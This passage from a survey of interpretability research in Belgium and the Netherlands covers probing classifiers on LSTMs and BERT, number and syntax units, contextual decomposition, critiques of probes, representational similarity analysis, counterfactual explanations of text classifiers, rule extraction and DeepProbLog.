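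As Belinkov explains, researchers train the classifier separately from the original model, so decoding a property shows only that the hidden states are correlated with it. The intervention added evidence that the LSTM used at least some of the information the classifier had found.

The evidence covers one property in one model. Belinkov discusses it alongside a later experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's vectors and found that a property could be easy to decode without being very important to the model's predictions. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) raises another concern, that gradient-based changes have no strong theoretical guarantee of leaving other information intact. Giulianelli and colleagues did compare the LSTM's overall predictions with and without the intervention on a small set of sentences,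 and found no large differences.

Combining a probe with an intervention has since become common. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to recover the board position from the internal state of a transformer trained on Othello moves, then edited that state to represent a different position, which changed the moves the model predicted. *MetaOthello* (2026) builds on a simpler version of this edit, which only requires adding a vector to the internal state.

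### Two units for number

A classifier uses all the units together and doesn't show which ones matter. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, by Yair Lakretz, Hupkes and four others, tested the same LSTM on agreement while setting its 1,300 units to zero one at a time. The test sentences followed fixed patterns, such as *The boy near the cars greets the guy*, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

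Only two units, both in the upper layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance when removed individually, and only on sentences where a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on sentences like *The boys near the car greet* from 92.0% to 48.0%, but sentences with singular subjects were largely unaffected. Removing unit 988 reduced accuracy on sentences like *The boy near the cars greets* from 87.2% to 54.2%, with little effect on sentences with plural subjects. When the subject stood next to the verb, removing either unit made little difference.

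The LSTM's update rule shows how such a unit can hold on to a number:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*C̃*ₜ

*C*ₜ is the content of the unit's memory cell, *C̃*ₜ is the candidate new content, and the forget gate *f*ₜ and input gate *i*ₜ lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, the input gate opens and the unit stores the subject's number. From then until the verb, *f*ₜ stays near 1 and *i*ₜ near 0, so *C*ₜ stays close to *C*ₜ₋₁ and the attractor can't overwrite the stored number. Recordings from both units largely followed this pattern. At the output layer, the units' connections to singular and plural verbs had opposite signs.

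To find what controlled the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how deeply each word was embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure and examined the units it relied on most. Unit 1150 stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause containing another verb, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards. It had unusually strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While active, it therefore preserved the stored number and prevented new nouns from overwriting it. This is a good argument against the view that the LSTM succeeded only through shortcuts such as copying the number of the first noun, because part of the mechanism followed the structure of the sentence.

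The LSTM also had ten other units that served as shortcuts by encoding the number of the most recent noun. Removing them made the model worse on easy sentences. The long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, so interference from these short-range units may have caused the errors. *Under the Hood* explains errors differently, reporting that the subject's number was often poorly encoded from the beginning. Neither study settles why the explanations differ, but the sentences could be the reason, since Giulianelli and colleagues analysed varied sentences from Wikipedia and Lakretz and colleagues used short templates.

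*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) used these units to study sentences in which one agreement relation sits inside another. Transformers also struggle with such sentences. According to an abstract in Hupkes's publication list, their accuracy fell from near perfect to below chance when only three words were added to the inner relation.

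### *Not*, *never* and *any*

In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) studied negative polarity items, words such as *any* that need a licensing context such as negation. *Bill did not buy any books* is fine, but *Bill did buy any books* is not. Agreement is mainly a matter of syntax, but negative polarity items also depend on meaning. One influential theory says that licensing contexts allow inferences from the general to the particular. If Bill did not buy books, then he did not buy old books, but if he did buy books, they need not have been old. The theory has exceptions, and linguists have no complete account of where negative polarity items can occur.

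Jumelet and Hupkes took about 112,000 sentences with *any* or a related word, such as *anybody*, from a collection of books. They removed the negation, replaced *any* with *some*, or did both, and compared the probabilities the LSTM gave to each version. The LSTM strongly preferred *any* after a negation. Removing a word from a natural sentence tends to make the sentence less probable anyway, so it is better to compare *any* with *some* in the same rewritten sentence. Without the negation, *any* was more probable than *some* in only 19.1% of cases, so the LSTM was responding to the negation and not just to the other words around it.

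The effect weakened as the distance between the negation and *any* increased. In 47.2% of the sentences, *any* came two positions after the negation, and these sentences accounted for most of the overall result.

They also trained a classifier to assign each word to one of five classes: before the negation's scope, the negation itself, inside the scope, the word *any*, or after the scope. In *The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully*, the scope ends after *relatives*. The classifier was 89.7% accurate with the LSTM's hidden states, compared with 72.5% for a baseline that used a sum of word vectors. It labelled 56.8% of whole sentences without an error, compared with 22.1% for the baseline. It was least accurate on words after the scope, at 75.2%, mainly because of longer sentences.

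These results show that the LSTM tracked where a negation applies, but not that it had learned the rule about inferences, because all the licensing words were simple negatives such as *not* and *never*. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) later tested directly for a connection with inference and found one.

### Singular and masculine by default

All of these methods start with a hypothesis about what to look for. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, used contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch and others had introduced a year earlier. It requires no extra training. The method divides every hidden state into two parts, **h** = **β** + **γ**, where **β** comes from a chosen word or phrase and **γ** from everything else. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next word divides in the same way:

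**z** = **Dh** + **b** = **Dβ** + **Dγ** + **b**

**D** holds the weights of the output layer and **b** its intercepts, which are constants added to each word's score whatever the input is.

The difficulty comes from the LSTM's nonlinear functions, because tanh(*x* + *y*) is not tanh(*x*) + tanh(*y*). The method gives each term its average effect over all the orders in which the terms could be added, which is known in game theory as the Shapley value. Suppose *x* = 2 and *y* = 0.5. Then *x* contributes tanh(2) = 0.96 if it is added first and tanh(2.5) − tanh(0.5) = 0.52 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.74. The share of *y* is 0.24, and the two shares add up to tanh(2.5), apart from rounding.

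Gates multiply information from different words, so the researcher also has to decide which products belong to the chosen phrase. The original method left out any product that involved other words. Jumelet and colleagues noted that this loses something important for agreement, because the subject determines the form of the verb but the words in between determine when that information should be released. Their generalised version counts information from the subject even when other words control the gate it passes through. It can also isolate the contribution of the intercepts, which the gates also have. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) presents an open-source library of such analysis techniques.

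They applied the method to the sentence patterns of Lakretz and colleagues and recorded how often the LSTM would choose the right verb with only part of its information.

| Sentence begins | Full LSTM | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject, without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
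| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The intercepts alone nearly always favoured a singular verb, while predictions of a plural verb depended on the subject. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, since the LSTM predicts a singular verb unless the input provides enough evidence for a plural. This would also explain why a plural attractor after a singular subject causes more errors than a singular attractor after a plural subject, since the plural noun provides evidence against the default and the singular noun adds little.

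The LSTM's singular default came from the intercepts inside its gates, and it is still unclear why it arose there during training. Verb frequency does not explain it, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent as the singular forms in the training text. (In English, the plural *greet* is also the infinitive and the form used after *I* and *you*.) The intercepts of the output layer reflected this difference and favoured plural verbs on average.

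The second experiment used sentences such as *The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him*. When both people in the sentence were men, the LSTM preferred *he* to *she* as the next pronoun in every case. When both were women, it did so in only 1.2% of cases. The decomposition showed that the prediction drew on the person of the matching gender, so the model connected pronouns to people. The researchers then replaced the gendered nouns with job titles that are neutral but stereotypically male or female, such as *doctor* and *nurse*. With two stereotypically female jobs, the LSTM still preferred *he* 84.6% of the time. The intercepts alone again favoured one answer, *he*. Unlike the default in the first experiment, *he* was also the more common word, by nearly four to one, so frequency may explain this default but not the earlier one.

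The exact shares depend on how the method divides credit. In an earlier version of the paper, Jumelet and colleagues followed Murdoch in always adding the intercepts first, which gives the intercepts a larger share. For sentences beginning *The boy near the cars*, accuracy for the subject without intercepts was 14.3% in that version and 60.5% in the final one. The general finding is more reliable than any single percentage, because the default appeared under both rules and a second, independently trained language model gave similar results.

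A default of this kind is hard to find with methods that score only the input words, because it isn't in any of them. It could also survive attempts to remove gender bias from a model's word vectors. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that this may help explain Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that such attempts are superficial.

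## The BlackboxNLP workshop and the doubts about probing, from 2018

The two Amsterdam studies from 2018, on verb agreement and on *any*, both appeared at BlackboxNLP (2018), the first workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for natural language processing (NLP). Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, founded the workshop with Chrupała and Alishahi from Tilburg. They held it in Brussels on 1 November, alongside EMNLP, a large NLP conference. The organisers received 76 submissions, and the programme had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters. More than 600 people signed up.

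Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) sorted most of the work into four kinds in their report on the workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. Some researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. Others tried to decode information from hidden states, usually with diagnostic classifiers. Others designed new networks that are easier to explain, and still others experimented with simplified or formal languages, like the arithmetic expressions in Amsterdam.

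*Under the Hood* won the best paper award, and several other papers came from the Low Countries. Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens, at the VU, tested whether word vectors encode properties such as being dangerous, which tigers and firearms share. Their preliminary results suggested that the vectors capture how people interact with things better than how things look. Lyan Verwimp and colleagues in Leuven measured how long an LSTM language model retains a word and found traces up to 30 steps later. Arianna Bisazza, then in Leiden, and Prajit Dhar added a large amount of French to a small Italian training set. The model became only modestly better at agreement in Italian, so it transferred little of what it had learned about French grammar.

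The founders worried that researchers had no agreed way to evaluate these methods. In many submissions, researchers only checked whether their results matched existing intuitions. In others, they asked people to rate explanations, but Alishahi and colleagues pointed out that people can find an explanation plausible even if it isn't faithful to the model.

BlackboxNLP has taken place every year since. Hupkes and Jumelet helped to organise some later editions, including one in 2023 with a panel on mechanistic interpretability. Hosein Mohebbi from Tilburg and Gabriele Sarti from Groningen were among the organisers of the eighth edition, BlackboxNLP (2025), in Suzhou, China. The organisers accepted 28 full papers from 99 submissions and ran a shared task on locating circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a behaviour. Mohebbi and Sarti, who had by then moved to Northeastern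 University, were also among the organisers of the ninth edition, scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for the ninth edition returned to the problem of evaluation, announcing a special track for papers that repeat established results with proper controls, report effect sizes and test other models and datasets. A separate BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge, with a deadline at the end of July, invited participants to recheck published work by strengthening the baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, trying it in new settings, or changing how its success is measured. The organisers welcomed negative results. They set the challenge partly because common methods, including probes, can produce convincing explanations of networks that have not learned anything.

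### Probes on untrained networks

This problem had already come up at the first workshop. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting words. They used probes to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, which is one of 1,327 much finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For comparison, they also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights.

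When trained on all the labelled data, the probe on the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than the probes on all the trained models and worse than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained LSTM preserved the identity of nearby words, and that the probe memorised which word combinations went with which labels. A random network can preserve this information because its hidden state still depends on the words it has received, even if it mixes them arbitrarily. They tested the idea by training probes to identify neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. A probe with enough data can therefore learn grammar by itself from hidden states that only preserve the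 words.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a different baseline, which keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. In their control task for parts of speech, each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. *Key* might always be a "verb" and *cabinets* always a "preposition". These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

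They applied this to ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs that process text in both directions. A linear probe on its first LSTM layer was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

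The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model and reached 74.48% on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must be due entirely to the probe.

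### Counting the bits

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who both worked in Edinburgh and Amsterdam, wanted a measure that depended less on the size of the probe or the amount of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to get one.

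In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next block of labels | their hidden states)

Here, *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probe after *i* blocks. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Alice has to send 16 labels, each singular or plural, for the hidden states of two networks.

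| Labels sent | Labels available for training | Bits per label, network A | Bits per label, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total message | | 5 bits | 9 bits |

In the last block, both probes give the correct label a probability of about 0.92, so an accuracy test there would show no difference. The message for network A is shorter because its probe learned the pattern after a few examples. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the probe's weights in the message length and so favours simple probes.

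On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). Description length, measured with a variational code, ranked the two more sensibly, at 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones. On the next layer, the figures were 85 and 470. Voita and Titov then tried ten different probe settings on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while description length was always shorter for the real ones.

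The results were less clear for untrained networks. To label grammatical relations between words, the variational code needed 80 kilobits for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 103 for a version with random weights above the lowest layer. Accuracy was 94.0% and 90.3%, respectively. For coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer of the trained network needed slightly more bits than the random one under the variational code (56.8 against 54.3), but fewer under the online code (55 against 65). Description length is therefore a better measure than accuracy, but it does not remove the need for an untrained baseline. Researchers still use description length, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes an implementation.

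### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that simple probes are better. They argued that the natural aim of probing is to measure mutual information, which is how much a hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

If singular and plural are equally likely, the uncertainty *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. Suppose the hidden state leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the mutual information is 0.8 bits. A weak probe that needs 0.5 bits per label gives an estimate of 0.5 bits, and a stronger one that needs 0.3 gives 0.7. In theory, no probe's estimate can exceed the true value, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe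 has learned the task, because these are the same thing.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this argument that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence, assuming that every word in every context gets a unique vector. Under that mild assumption, no information is lost, and the network cannot add information about the sentence's grammar because it computes its hidden states from the sentence. They suggested that probing in this sense may not be well founded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

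They also compared BERT with vectors that represent each word without context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so the part-of-speech task was a poor test of what BERT does with context.

The two positions can be reconciled. Pimentel and colleagues are right that total information cannot distinguish a good representation from the raw text. But most researchers want to know whether the network has made the information easy to use, and description length is one way to measure that.

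### Comparing similarities

In Tilburg, Chrupała and Alishahi tried representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method that needs no classifier and that neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with computer models. To apply it to a language model, a researcher measures how similar the hidden states are for each pair of sentences, then how similar the sentences are in some other respect, such as grammar. The score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities. For example, three sentences form three pairs. If their hidden-state similarities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and their grammatical similarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 0.95. Basic RSA has no trainable parts, so it cannot learn the task itself.

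Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, wanted to compare hidden states with whole syntax trees, which are difficult for a simple classifier to predict. They measured the similarity of two trees by how many fragments the trees share. They first tested the method on LSTMs that processed arithmetic expressions like those used in Amsterdam. They reported their scores as correlations.

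| LSTM | Probe: depth of tree | RSA: depth of tree | RSA: shared tree fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Trained to calculate the value | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trained to predict the depth | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression with operators first | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The probe predicted the depth of an expression's tree quite well from the untrained LSTM, and better than from the LSTM that had learned to calculate. Without the first row, the score of 0.70 would look like evidence that the network had learned about structure by learning arithmetic. RSA gave the untrained LSTM a much lower score for depth and a negative score for shared fragments, so the effect of training on the last LSTM is larger than 0.53.

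On English sentences, the best layer of BERT had an RSA score of 0.32 with syntax trees, compared with 0.14 for an untrained BERT and 0.18 for word counts. RSA can miss information that a probe would find, because it compares representations as a whole and a property that accounts for only a small part of the hidden state has little effect on the score.

At the workshop's second edition, the Amsterdam researchers Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues presented *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), which used RSA to compare language models with brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They also compared each model with itself while varying how many preceding sentences it received. The lower layers of the LSTMs, which were less sensitive to distant context than the upper ones, were the most similar to the brain data. For several models, extra context reduced the similarity. The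 correlations were low overall, and they found no evidence in the scans of the deeper processing that connects information across sentences.

### Three speech models, trained and untrained

The Tilburg group then compared probes and RSA. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) asked how well each method detects phonemes in speech models and whether it can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. None of the earlier phoneme-probing studies they reviewed, including the Tilburg study from 2017, had reported results for an untrained network.

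The researchers used three models. The first was a speech recognition transformer with 12 encoder layers, which got 2.6% of words wrong on clear recordings. The second was a four-layer recurrent model that improved on Tilburg's earlier model for matching spoken captions to photographs. The third had nearly the same recurrent design but learned to transcribe the captions. It got 24.4% of words wrong because they had designed it for comparison, not accuracy.

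They applied each method at two scales. At the local scale, a probe predicted the phoneme at a single moment from the hidden state at that moment, and RSA tested whether two moments with the same phoneme had similar hidden states. At the global scale, they combined the hidden states of a whole utterance into one vector. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and RSA compared the vectors with the similarity of the phoneme sequences:

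sim(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (number of edits that turn *a* into *b*) / (length of the longer sequence)

*Cat* and *cap* each have three phonemes and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The researchers combined the hidden states using either a plain average or a weighted average with learned weights. They scored each probe by the fraction by which it reduced the error of always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is wrong 40% of the time and the probe is wrong 10% of the time, the score is 0.75.

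For the transformer, every method except local RSA showed a large difference between the trained and untrained versions. In the recurrent caption-matching model, the trained and untrained networks had similar scores at the local scale in every layer, for both the probe and RSA, but their scores separated clearly at the global scale from the first recurrent layer onwards. The transcription model, also recurrent, showed the same overall pattern. Local RSA gave low scores throughout, possibly because most pairs of moments have different phonemes, which limits the correlation.

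The networks' designs probably explain the difference. An untrained recurrent layer mixes the sound at each moment with what came just before, and this local context helps a probe identify phonemes. An untrained transformer layer mixes in sound from the whole recording, which is much less useful.

Chrupała and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Run every analysis on an untrained version of the network as well. Most of the untrained scores were well above zero, and some were close to those of the trained networks.
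- Don't rely on one method. With only the local probe, they would have concluded that training had little effect on how the recurrent networks encode phonemes.
- Use global methods alongside local ones, because their results were more consistent. The plain average was also more reliable than the learned one, which was harder to train.

The third recommendation rests on the debatable assumption that a good method should separate trained from untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues note that averaging an untrained recurrent network's hidden states over time brings them close to zero, which removes most of the information. Part of the gap at the global scale may therefore come from the averaging. If the untrained network does preserve phonemes from moment to moment, the local probe detected them correctly.

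### What a probe can still show

A probe's accuracy on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned something. If the same probe, on the same data, is clearly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained network with the same design, that is good evidence that training made the information easier to extract. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a better probe might have succeeded.

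Comparisons within one network are also less vulnerable to these objections. In the Amsterdam arithmetic study, the researchers tested both strategies with the same type of probe, so the probe's power alone cannot explain why the cumulative strategy fit better. Running totals may, however, be easier to compute from the input. To show that a network uses the information, researchers need an intervention such as the one in *Under the Hood*.

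*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper similarly reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. It also cites cases in which causal methods, which intervene on the network, found explanations in random networks, and argues that large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour. It proposes testing every finding against randomised versions of the network. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

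Researchers in AI safety face the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, still presents Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as the way to check a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies a newer type of probe, which takes the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. This probe has no classifier that could memorise labels, so control tasks do not transfer directly. The paper instead compares its results with random labels and random directions, and describes its own subfield as lacking the discipline of the earlier probing literature.

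## Rules, counterfactuals and logic in Antwerp, Ghent and Leuven, 2014 to 2026

People whose loan application or web page has been rejected by a classifier usually want to know which evidence decided the case. Belgian groups have worked on this question in two ways. Researchers in Antwerp and Ghent looked for explanations of decisions made by trained models, while researchers in Leuven, partly together with Ghent, built systems with reasoning steps that people can read.

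### The fewest words that change the answer

David Martens in Antwerp and Foster Provost in New York started from a problem in online advertising. Companies don't want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so they use classifiers to keep them off such pages. Staff have to explain to customers why the classifier blocked a particular page. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the document's class, but only if every word in the set is removed. This is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision.

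In an invented example, a classifier starts at −0.5, adds a weight for each word on a page and flags the page as adult if the total is above zero. The page contains *adult* (0.6), *enter* (0.5), *welcome* (0.3) and *policy* (−0.2), for a total of 0.7. Removing *adult* leaves 0.1, so the page is still flagged. Removing *enter* as well gives −0.4, which changes the class, so *adult* and *enter* together are one explanation. *Adult* and *welcome* are another, as are *enter* and *welcome*. A decision can have several equally short explanations, and a user who sees only one may give its words too much importance.

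Trying every combination of words soon takes too long. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried this approach on a classifier that guesses people's gender from the films they have watched. For a person who had watched 34 films, the smallest explanation contained six of them, and the search took almost two hours.

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, first removes each word on its own. If no single removal changes the class, it starts from the one that moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries removing each remaining word as well. It repeats this step with whichever combination has moved the score furthest so far. For a linear classifier like the one above, this amounts to removing words in order of their contribution, and Martens and Provost proved that it always finds a smallest explanation.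 This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear models.

They tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Their linear classifier labelled 96.2% of the test pages correctly, but it was hard to summarise as a whole. A decision tree with 327 nodes, fitted to imitate a classifier of this kind, had a fidelity of only 87%. Listing the words with the largest weights was no better, since it took more than 2,000 words to explain half of the flagged pages.

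Explanations of single pages were much shorter. SEDC found an explanation of at most 30 words for 76% of the correctly flagged pages, and the smallest explanations averaged 15 words. For pages flagged by mistake, the figures were 90% and nine words. One harmless page changed class when SEDC removed the words *searches* and *airline*, which gave the developers a specific error to investigate. Other apparent mistakes had explanations full of explicit words, which suggested that the human labels were wrong.

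These explanations are faithful in a narrow sense, because removing the words changes the predicted class, but they don't describe how the model combined the words. Martens and Provost also excluded uses such as credit scoring where regulators require a justification for every decision the system could make, often before anyone uses it. Explaining one decision at a time can't provide that.

### Starting from a ranking

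LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution methods, switch off different parts of an input, record how the model's score changes and fit a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights rank the features by importance, but they don't show how many of the top features it took to produce the decision. To find out, Ramon and colleagues removed features from the top of the ranking until the class changed. They called the resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C and compared them with SEDC on 13 datasets, three of text and ten of behaviour, such as films watched or pages liked. Each method had up to two minutes to find an explanation of at most 30 features.

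| Method | Decisions explained, linear models | Decisions explained, nonlinear models | Range of computing times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 99.0% | 88.5% | 0 to 212 seconds |
| LIME-C | 98.5% | 91.8% | 0 to 9 seconds |
| SHAP-C | 97.2% | 89.3% | 0 to 9 seconds |

SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median below one second on every dataset. It had trouble with some nonlinear models because removing any single feature left the score unchanged. The search then had to continue from a random choice and sometimes reached its limit of 50 steps. SHAP-C left a quarter of the decisions of one nonlinear fraud model unexplained until Ramon and colleagues increased the number of samples. They recommended LIME-C as the most consistent of the three.

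The choice of method hardly mattered for text. Every method explained at least 98.9% of the decisions on all three datasets. With the linear model for newsgroup posts, each method's median explanation had two words, compared with 11 when words were removed at random. These classifiers ignored word order, so they were not affected by the kind of broken sentences that weakened Tilburg's omission score.

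### Rules that imitate a network

A counterfactual explanation covers one document. Rule extraction aims to describe a whole model by fitting readable rules to its predictions. In Antwerp, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, tried this on a network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network had two hidden layers and an F-score of 0.82. (The F-score combines precision, the share of a classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.)

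They calculated how a tiny increase in each word's value would affect the network's score for the class it had chosen. They multiplied this gradient by the word's actual value and kept only the sign, so a word became 1 if it supported the chosen class, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if it was absent. A standard algorithm called RIPPER then used the 1,000 most important words to learn if-then-else rules that predicted the network's answers.

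One simple rule predicted electronics if *circuit* supported the chosen class, and it was correct for all 32 posts it covered. Another predicted electronics when *used* was present and eight other words, including *key* and *medication*, were absent. It matched the network on 36 of 43 posts. Sushil and colleagues interpreted this second rule as a process of elimination, in which the absence of *key* counts against cryptography and the absence of *medication* against medicine.

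The rules reproduced the network's answers with an F-score of 0.80. When a rule assigned a class, it usually matched the network's answer (precision 0.95), but the rules missed almost a third of the network's assignments (recall 0.69). The score would probably be lower on new posts, because the researchers fitted the rules to the network's predictions on the test documents and kept the best of many runs.

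Different runs also produced different rules. In lists that scored within 1% of the best one, an average of between 50% (for cryptography) and 79% (for space) of the rules exactly matched those in the chosen list. Yet these lists gave the same answer as the chosen one for 94% to 97% of the posts. Several lists therefore fitted the network's behaviour about equally well, and fidelity alone isn't enough to determine which of them, if any, describes its computation. A reader also can't apply all the rules to a post by hand, because the values 1 and −1 come from the network's gradients.

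The rules also ignored word order. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) extended the approach to recurrent networks with rules about skipgrams, sequences of words that may have other words between them. They reported high fidelity on an artificial dataset about identifying sepsis and on clinical and sentiment data.

### Letters and linguists' rules

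Sushil and colleagues did not expect their rules to match human intuitions, but in Ghent, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) tested for such a match in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. They trained two types of network to predict grammatical features, such as gender, number and tense, from the letters of single words in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. One was an LSTM that processed each word in both directions, and the other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position. Average accuracy was between 89% and 95%, compared with 70% to 82% for always guessing the most common answer.

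The Ghent researchers scored each letter's contribution with contextual decomposition, which Jumelet and colleagues later generalised in Amsterdam. The method had existed only for LSTMs, so they derived a version for convolutional networks. They checked it by adding an artificial character to Spanish words. The character always received the highest score when it perfectly predicted that a word was singular, and its contribution became irrelevant when it was equally common in singular and plural words.

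They then compared the scores with 755 cases in which linguists had marked the letters responsible for a feature. In the Spanish word *económicas*, for example, *a* marks the feminine and *s* the plural. The linguists' segment was one of the two highest-scoring unbroken sequences of the same length in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network.

Both networks relied on the Swedish ending *na* as a sign of the plural, although linguists assign that meaning to the ending before it. The sign is reliable because *na* occurs only after certain plural endings. In the Finnish *olivat* ("were"), *i* marks the past tense, but the LSTM gave the most weight to the neighbouring *v* and still predicted correctly. The networks had found regularities that predict the right answer, and these often, but not always, matched linguists' rules.

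The Spanish verb *gusta* ("likes") ends in *a* like many feminine words. The convolutional network treated the *a* as evidence for the feminine and the stem *gust* as evidence against it, and correctly classified the word as having no gender. Godin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 243 words that end in *a* but aren't feminine, 44 of which the network had wrongly labelled feminine. The evidence for the feminine was similar in these 44 words and the rest. The evidence against it seemed stronger in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The explanation of *gusta* may therefore not hold for such words in general.

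### Adding handwritten digits

All of these methods reconstruct reasons after training. Luc De Raedt's group in Leuven had long worked on ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with facts that are true with a given probability. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) let a neural network supply those probabilities. Thomas Demeester in Ghent was one of the project's two senior researchers.

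Their best-known example adds two handwritten digits. A network takes one image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains the rule that two images have the sum *Z* if the first shows some digit *X*, the second shows some digit *Y*, and *X* + *Y* = *Z*. The network therefore only has to learn to recognise digits, not to add them.

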